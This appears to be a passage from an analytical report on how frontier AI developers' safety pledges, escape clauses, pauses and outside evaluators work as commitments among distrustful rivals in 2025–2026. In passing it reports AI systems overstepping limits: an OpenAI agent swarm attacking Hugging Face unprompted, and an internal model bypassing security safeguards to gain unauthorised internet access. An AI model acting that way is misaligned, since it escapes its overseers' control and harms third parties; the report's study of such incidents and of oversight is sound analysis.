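| Unconditional | The rival can exploit the developer for as long as it keeps its word | Both promises hold if both developers keep their word, but neither may want to make one |

An *escape clause* lets a developer relax its promise when rivals do not keep comparable ones. Whether it works between developers that distrust each other depends on the standard of proof. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is being careful. A promise that starts only when the developer is 90 per cent sure its rival is careful would never start, but one that lapses only when the developer is 90 per cent sure its rival is careless would stay in force, because the developer is only 70 per cent sure of that.

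An escape clause that is hard to trigger can therefore sustain a commitment that distrustful developers would never have started together. The drawback is that the developer keeps holding back even when it believes its rival probably isn't. Its 30 per cent trust in its rival is well below the two-thirds threshold in the test-sharing example, so something else, such as its reputation or its board, has to make it keep the commitment.

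An unconditional promise can reassure a rival in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it invites exploitation.

### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI asked for nothing in return because it wanted to prevent a race late in development in which nobody had time for precautions.

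OpenAI would have had to judge whether the rival's values and progress met the condition. If it doubted the rival's values, it had no obligation to the rival, so distrust alone could have kept the promise from ever taking effect. The charter also left the details to "case-by-case agreements", which the two companies would have had to negotiate just when the leader had the most to gain from finishing alone.

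The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer contain this promise, according to Euronews (2026). That month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the answer to the corrupting appeal of such powerful technology was to share it widely, so that nobody held "the ring". That aim fits badly with putting OpenAI's resources behind a single leading project.

### Escape clauses at OpenAI and Google

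OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its policy on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI revised it in April 2025 and wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) quoted these words and reported that they had drawn criticism.

The full clause is narrower than the announcement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released such a system without comparable safeguards. The company may then relax its own safeguards in that area only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

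The condition about overall risk is easier to meet for some dangers than for others. Suppose that a model without safeguards brings a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If the danger is a terrorist who needs a model's help, one unprotected model is enough, and a second may leave the total close to 10 per cent. If the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each model adds a separate 10 per cent chance, and two models bring the total to 19 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A rival's carelessness is therefore a much weaker excuse for relaxing precautions against loss of control than for relaxing those against terrorist misuse.

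Even when the risk is misuse, this reasoning can keep two developers from adopting safeguards that would remove most of the danger if both adopted them. Each can correctly observe that its own safeguards would achieve little while the other has none.

In 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

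Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in 2025. It recommended certain safeguards to the whole industry because, it said, they protect society effectively only if all relevant developers provide similar protection. It added that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It could use this wording to justify either waiting for rivals to begin or stopping because they had not, and the wording sets no standard of proof comparable to OpenAI's. Google has since revised its policy, and its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, so the 2025 wording may not be its current position.

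### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause the development of more capable models whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for them. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic said in a footnote that it would not treat its own model as less dangerous just because other companies' models were dangerous too.

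This was close to an unconditional promise, although Anthropic kept the right to change the policy through a formal process. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still required a pause in training if a new model needed security measures that were not ready. But it also had an escape clause, again in a footnote, under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

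Anthropic's clause was easier to trigger than OpenAI's, which required OpenAI to confirm something that had already happened. Anthropic's also applied when a rival was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, so Anthropic could have acted on a forecast.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company's own plans include keeping its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons and publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It calls the wider recommendations something it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix then makes three promises that depend on competitors:

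| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, delaying if necessary |
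| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The promise that applies when Anthropic is ahead protects it well. If Anthropic leads by nine months and considers three months a significant lead, it can delay for about six months before a rival that keeps going narrows the gap to three months and the promise stops applying. A delay of up to six months shortens Anthropic's lead but does not put it behind.

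A promise to match careful competitors takes effect once rivals are demonstrably careful, even if they have promised nothing. Two developers that both made this promise would have to stay careful if both already were, but if neither was careful, neither would have to start. The pledges in Han and colleagues' model avoid this problem because both developers agree at the same time.

There is a large gap between these two situations. If a competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic has neither a significant lead nor uniformly careful rivals, so the appendix does not require it to delay. A developer is also most vulnerable to exploitation in this situation, and one careless company is enough to create it. If Anthropic had five relevant competitors, and each independently had an 80 per cent chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, all five would do so only about 33 per cent of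 the time.

The two promises to delay also apply only to "highly capable" models. In February, that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic later revised the definition, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), numbered 3.4, a model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

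The table of promises was the same in July, but Anthropic had added in April that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. A rival can't rely much on a promise to consider pausing.

### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

In the new policy, Anthropic mainly argued that developers face a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

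In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons, based on two and a half years of experience. It had hoped that other companies and governments would act once a model crossed a danger threshold, but the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

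Anthropic also found that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it expected to need might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a RAND report, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. A company that promised not to proceed without such security might have to stop indefinitely. Anthropic could have defined the requirements to be easy to meet, but said this would have defeated their purpose.

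Critics can find evidence for the old approach in the same announcement. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that its own policy led it to develop better safeguards. Those companies may have had other reasons, but on Anthropic's account, going first encouraged others to follow. Anthropic gave up some of that influence by making its most demanding promise depend on rivals.

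Accounts also differ on what Anthropic had promised. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, say the old policy contained a commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic insider who had pushed for the change, argues that the company could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. The post admits that people could easily think Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause even if rivals did not, and that the company was responsible for this impression.

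A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed to an earlier essay about such policies, which promised to delay AI development "if needed". The commenter thought it would be odd if that had meant "unless other groups are not also delaying". The 2025 footnote supports the insider's account, at least for that version. But a footnote is easy to miss, and the 2023 footnote had rejected rivals' dangerous models as an excuse.

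If a rival understood the original promise to mean that Anthropic would pause alone, the revision gives it a reason to discount Anthropic's next promise, even if the company never broke its own rules. But Anthropic announced the change openly and before the stricter requirements applied. It would have damaged trust more by leaving an impossible promise in its policy and ignoring it when the time came.

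### How a mistake can end both promises

Escape clauses can undo safety commitments even if nobody cheats. Suppose two developers have each promised to keep strict safeguards unless the other defects. Both keep their word, but each has a 5 per cent chance per quarter of wrongly concluding that the other has defected. The probability that both promises survive the first quarter is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. Over two years, the developers have 16 chances to make this mistake, one each per quarter, so the probability that both promises survive falls to 0.95 to the power 16, or about 44 per cent.

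A single mistake usually ends both promises, because once one developer has wrongly relaxed its safeguards, the other can correctly observe that its rival has defected. With six developers, each judging the others as a group once a quarter, the chance that no promise lapses by mistake in two years falls to about 9 per cent.

These figures assume that errors are independent. If the same false rumours misled both developers, they would err in the same quarters, and the probability that both promises survive would be 66 per cent rather than 44. Waiting for confirmation helps more. If errors are independent and each developer acts only after reaching the same conclusion in two consecutive quarters, much as players waited for a second defection in the experiments with misread moves, the probability rises from 44 to about 97 per cent. In practice the gain would be smaller, because evidence that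 misleads a developer in March may well mislead it again in June. Waiting also gives a real cheat another quarter to exploit the promise.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage from one mistake. Suppose two developers with this rule both have safeguards worth 8 out of 10. One mistakenly rates the other at 5 and drops to 6. The other correctly rates it at 6 and drops to 7. When the first developer discovers its error, it has to return to at least 8 to be more protective than its rival.

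The rule fails if each developer consistently underrates the other. Suppose each sees the other's safeguards as 3 points weaker than they are, and always drops to one point above what it sees. If the second developer is actually at 8, the first rates it at 5 and drops to 6. The second then rates the first at 3 and drops to 4, after which the first rates the second at 1 and drops to 2. At every step, each developer believes it is the more careful of the two. Such underrating is plausible because companies keep many safeguards secret to stop attackers from getting around them.

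### Who decides, and on what evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic each decide for themselves whether a rival's conduct has changed their own safety obligations. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group assesses whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under OpenAI's framework, the group is supposed to use public evidence about other companies' safeguards when it considers the risk from their models. Public evidence may be enough to show that a rival has released a dangerous model, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the rival has no undisclosed safeguards.

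Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make most decisions under it. The February version adds that when the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to risks that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management, must approve the Risk Report. That report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its competitors.

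Outside experts must review some of these reports and may publish their criticism, but they cannot block a decision. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

Each company has a stake in how it judges its rivals, because finding them careless can free it from a burdensome obligation. The standard of proof determines how much this matters. Under OpenAI's clause, OpenAI must keep its safeguards if it is in doubt about a rival, whereas Anthropic's promises to delay let it continue if it is unsure whether it is far enough ahead or whether its competitors are careful enough. Anthropic's arrangement would be easier to abuse for a company that wanted to exploit its rivals' restraint, since the company would only have to remain unconvinced.

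Neither company's competitor clause requires it to hear the rival's side before acting. OpenAI must announce an adjustment, which at least gives the rival a chance to correct a mistake. An outside assessor with access to both companies could settle the facts more reliably, but both would have to grant that access before a dispute arose.

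## The pledges of July to November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave outside assessors lasting access to its offices and systems, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Over the summer, employees of the rival companies had publicly asked for a way to slow down together.

### A request from inside the companies

In July, 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down deliberately.

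The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Signing was easy and committed them to nothing. But John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped to establish *common knowledge* that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on.

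Common knowledge can ease the doubt that prevents cooperation in an assurance game. After the July letter, each company could see that senior people at the others were asking for a way to slow down. The letter would change little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company does better by defecting even if it expects the others to cooperate.

Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

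### Anthropic's offer and OpenAI's reply

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (*recursive self-improvement*). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer without being asked to. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He thought every leading developer should act as if the incident had happened to it.

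Amodei proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. *Embedded evaluators* are outside assessors with lasting access to a company, close to what an employee has. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He considered them the key to verifying any promise about pace.

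Altman replied almost immediately that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), and OpenAI promised embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also expressed support, but President Trump was sceptical. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, already supported having the ability to slow down, as a Google researcher had noted in a comment on the July letter.

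Anthropic could make this offer without much trust in OpenAI. If OpenAI had not replied, Anthropic would have shown its secrets to evaluators but not to its rival. In the payoff table, cooperating alone would have been only slightly worse than mutual defection, so the trust threshold was low. An offer to stop training unilaterally would have exposed Anthropic much more.

On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. AP reported that it also covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. It included more companies than the two that had already promised evaluators, but an external auditor could have far less access than evaluators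 who work in a company's offices.

### The evaluators at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators have started work at Anthropic. On 15 October, the company announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had company computers, office space and access to internal systems. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, this access was roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with METR's team much as they would with a colleague.

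METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architectural details could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it generally tries to share them when the stakes justify it. Binding agreements cover what the evaluators learn, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to that information.

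METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has no veto. Anthropic can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

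METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval but receive less information than METR. Organisations in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators, although it says they must be financially and operationally independent of it. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets. Zvi praised the companies for letting evaluators in but thought they were not giving the full employee-like access they had promised.

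In November, METR publicly estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping to develop them. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

That study is an imperfect test of the new arrangement. METR began it in August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedded team. The finding also supported Amodei's argument for slowing down, so Anthropic had little reason to suppress it. A report that the company had broken one of its own rules would be a better test.

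OpenAI's version was still only a promise in mid-October. Zvi wrote in December that "the labs" were letting evaluators in, but he did not describe OpenAI's terms.

### Pauses and delays

OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. AP reported at the time that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

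On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had voluntarily taken several steps, including moving the pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The delay was meant to help the company improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy the model. An AP story carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

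Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up about half of it. But smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei acknowledged that this would make up for some but not all of the lost time.

Anthropic also kept selling new products. It released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, according to TechTrenches, although it was holding back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better. Earlier in the year it had held Mythos back for longer, from February to June. Amodei said this had probably given up a significant part of a lead of several months.

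Anthropic's other new rule is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on alignment, safety and security is exempt. Amodei presents the rule as an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

If a company trained such a model every four months, a 14-day rule would keep its newest model out of capability research for about 12 per cent of the time, while a legal wait of 60 to 90 days would do so for between half and three quarters of the time. The exemption leaves room for judgement, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as either safety or capability work, and the company decides which.

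### OpenAI's case for shared standards

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. Developers would raise the limits as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

OpenAI had said that the September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company gave this as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be careful without losing ground to rivals. If every developer followed such a standard, the only outcomes left in the payoff table would be mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so no developer would risk cooperating alone or gain by defecting on a cooperator.

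Such a standard needs a measure that applies to every company. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. It suggests tracking models' capabilities with *perplexity* and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower figure means better prediction.

Pachocki, who had called for shared measures in an essay on 22 November, acknowledged that companies calculate perplexity differently. Two rivals could therefore both report honest figures and still misjudge who was ahead. If one model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 16, its perplexity for that word is 16. Another model might process the word as two halves and give each correct half a probability of 1 in 4. It predicts the word equally well, because 1/4 × 1/4 is 1/16, but its perplexity for each half is only 4.

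Someone would also have to set and enforce the standard. OpenAI said in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety, but TechTrenches points out that its November proposal contains no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. An industry body could agree fairly easily on a common way to calculate perplexity, but antitrust law would make it riskier for that body to decide when its members must stop training.

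### The promises compared

The table omits the July letter because it was a request. The table includes OpenAI's pause because a rival might treat an action as evidence even without a prior promise.

| Step | Kind | What it costs | Can an outsider check it? | If the company fails to keep it | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Unilateral | Staff time, exposure of faults and secrets | Yes, METR can publish | METR can report it | Six METR staff at work |
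| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | Matching | Much the same | Yes, once evaluators can publish freely | Public criticism | Still a promise in mid-October |
| White House accord | Joint, six companies | Audits and internal controls | Partly, through auditors | No legal penalty | Signed; Anthropic has evaluators in place |
| OpenAI's September pause | Unilateral, after an incident | Lost training time | Hardly | OpenAI decides when to resume | Carried out, by OpenAI's account |
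| Anthropic's delay of pre-training | Unilateral | At least six weeks | Partly, through its statements to investors | Legal risk if it misled investors | Under way, by Anthropic's account |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Unilateral | Slower use of its newest model | Only if evaluators look | Evaluators could report it | Announced as an experiment |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Joint, if others agree | Possibly much slower progress | Not until there are thresholds | Not specified | A proposal |

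### Costly signals or cheap ones

Even a large sacrifice is poor evidence of good intentions if a selfish company would have made it too. An announcement that nobody can verify is also poor evidence.

In the earlier example, 90 per cent of trustworthy developers and 20 per cent of untrustworthy ones would take the first step, so taking it raised trust from 30 to 66 per cent. If the step is instead a delay that outsiders can't observe, and another 60 per cent of untrustworthy developers would announce it without carrying it out, then 27 trustworthy developers and 56 untrustworthy ones out of every 100 developers would make the announcement. Trust would therefore rise only to about 33 per cent.

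TechTrenches criticises Anthropic's delay on the grounds that nobody outside the company saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. However, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, TechTrenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something.

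According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to protect the new model's weights from theft, which a company interested only in profit would also want to do. If 60 per cent of untrustworthy developers would have delayed for that reason, then in the example, trust rises to 39 per cent.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, but this is inconclusive evidence of how costly the delay was. The rise suggests that investors were not alarmed, but it may have come partly from index funds, which had to buy the shares because a major index was adding them that day.

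OpenAI's September pause was probably expensive, but it came after a security failure. A company with no interest in cooperation might also have paused, to avoid a worse failure and possible lawsuits. The pause is therefore better evidence that OpenAI takes some dangers seriously than that it would keep a promise to a rival.

Embedding evaluators is the most informative of these steps, because a developer that intends to break its promises has more to fear than an honest one from people who can read its internal records and publish what they find. Anthropic's redactions and its freedom to choose its evaluators weaken the signal, but METR's right to dispute redactions publicly makes abuse harder to hide. METR could also strengthen the other signals by confirming when pre-training started and whether anyone broke the 14-day rule.

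### Whether the rivals were answering each other

Reciprocity had arguably begun. Anthropic took a verifiable step without demanding anything first and invited others to follow, and OpenAI promised the same. This is close to the method Osgood recommended during the Cold War. The companies did not need to trust each other much, because each could let evaluators in without giving its rival access.

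Anthropic also became less dependent on its rivals' behaviour. TechTrenches had dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge, in June, because it applied only if every rival slowed down too. The November delay had no such condition.

Beyond the evaluators, though, there is little evidence of reciprocity. OpenAI paused in September because of its own incident, and Anthropic had already decided on its delay by late October. Neither was a response to the other, and OpenAI's November essay proposed common limits rather than a matching delay. Both companies had embarrassing incidents and faced public pressure during these months, which could have led them to act similarly even if each had ignored the other.

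Amodei offers another explanation for why rivals copy each other, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI may have made its promise about evaluators partly to attract researchers, which would have required no trust in Anthropic.

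These explanations lead to different predictions. If OpenAI is reciprocating, it may withdraw if Anthropic's evaluators leave. If it is competing for staff, it may keep its evaluators anyway, but it is unlikely to copy a sacrifice that recruits and customers do not notice. Zvi's other objection to the Race to the Top is that a company that leads in order to influence its rivals also encourages them to race towards more powerful AI.

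### Why Amodei wants a law

Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The law he proposes would require companies to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and every frontier developer would have embedded evaluators. Companies would have to wait before using a new model to improve its successors.

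The law would also control the pace of development more directly. Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use to advance capabilities, but he prefers to stop them from training or deploying models above thresholds set by a regulator without matching safeguards.

A developer has less need to trust its rivals' intentions if it expects the law to bind them. Voluntary promises also don't cover companies that choose not to make them.

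A law can fail too. Zvi doubts that legislators could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He cites Anthropic, which wrote a separate safety framework to satisfy a California law, alongside the policy it treats as its real one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who thinks Amodei gives a great deal of attention to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it.

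A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October and was much weaker than Amodei's November proposals. TechTrenches reports that only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent danger of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A developer could skimp on safety for years without creating a danger that serious and immediate, so the bill would have done little to reassure a careful rival.

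### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to control it, often to keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

One reply is that Anthropic's Clark and Amodei are sincere in their concern and that the dispute reflects a real disagreement about the technology, as Albergotti (2025) judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. The economist Alex Tabarrok, as summarised by UA.News, argues in another reply that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the debate over AI is happening openly and much of the public is wary of the industry.

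The critics had a better argument in the leaked bill, which would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead promised to revise that part. In his November essay, Amodei took the opposite position from the bill, writing that federal law should set a minimum that states can add to, and that compliance should not protect companies from being sued for harm they cause through carelessness.

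Anthropic could be sincere about safety and still benefit from Amodei's proposed rules. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepts that the company's employees are genuinely worried but says it still profits from presenting itself as the safe developer. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most startups would be exempt. But a challenger that reached the frontier would have to pay for testing, evaluators and delays with far less money than Anthropic, which had just raised about $81 billion from its stock market listing.

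A rival that believes Sacks's accusation will also treat a voluntary delay by Anthropic as part of a campaign for favourable rules, and will barely trust the company more because of it. Embedded evaluators can show that the delay happened, but not why. Anthropic could answer this suspicion better by supporting rules that restrict it more than they restrict its challengers, such as waiting periods that lengthen with the size of a company's lead.

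### Developers that did not slow down

Google signed the White House accord but kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker, a weak source because it mostly reposts other sites' material, counts four releases in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. Releasing a model is different from training one, and Google may have taken precautions that outsiders could not see. Still, customers who wanted the newest model could turn to Google while Anthropic held back some of its own. OpenAI wants common standards to prevent that disadvantage.

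No Chinese developer signed the accord. Amodei believes American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If Chinese developers continued at full speed, six delays of six weeks each would use up almost all of a nine-month lead.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, concludes that American restraint alone cannot be enough because the American lead is short. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China still insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but go no faster than they needed to stay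 ahead.

As a signal, a pause of that kind would require a much greater sacrifice than Anthropic's six weeks, and Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. It would also be hard to verify their compliance with any agreement that followed. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei wants international agreements to guard against secret non-compliance. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which could carry a warning after an accident. But that arrangement provides no evaluators like METR's six at Anthropic to check how fast a Chinese company is training its next model.
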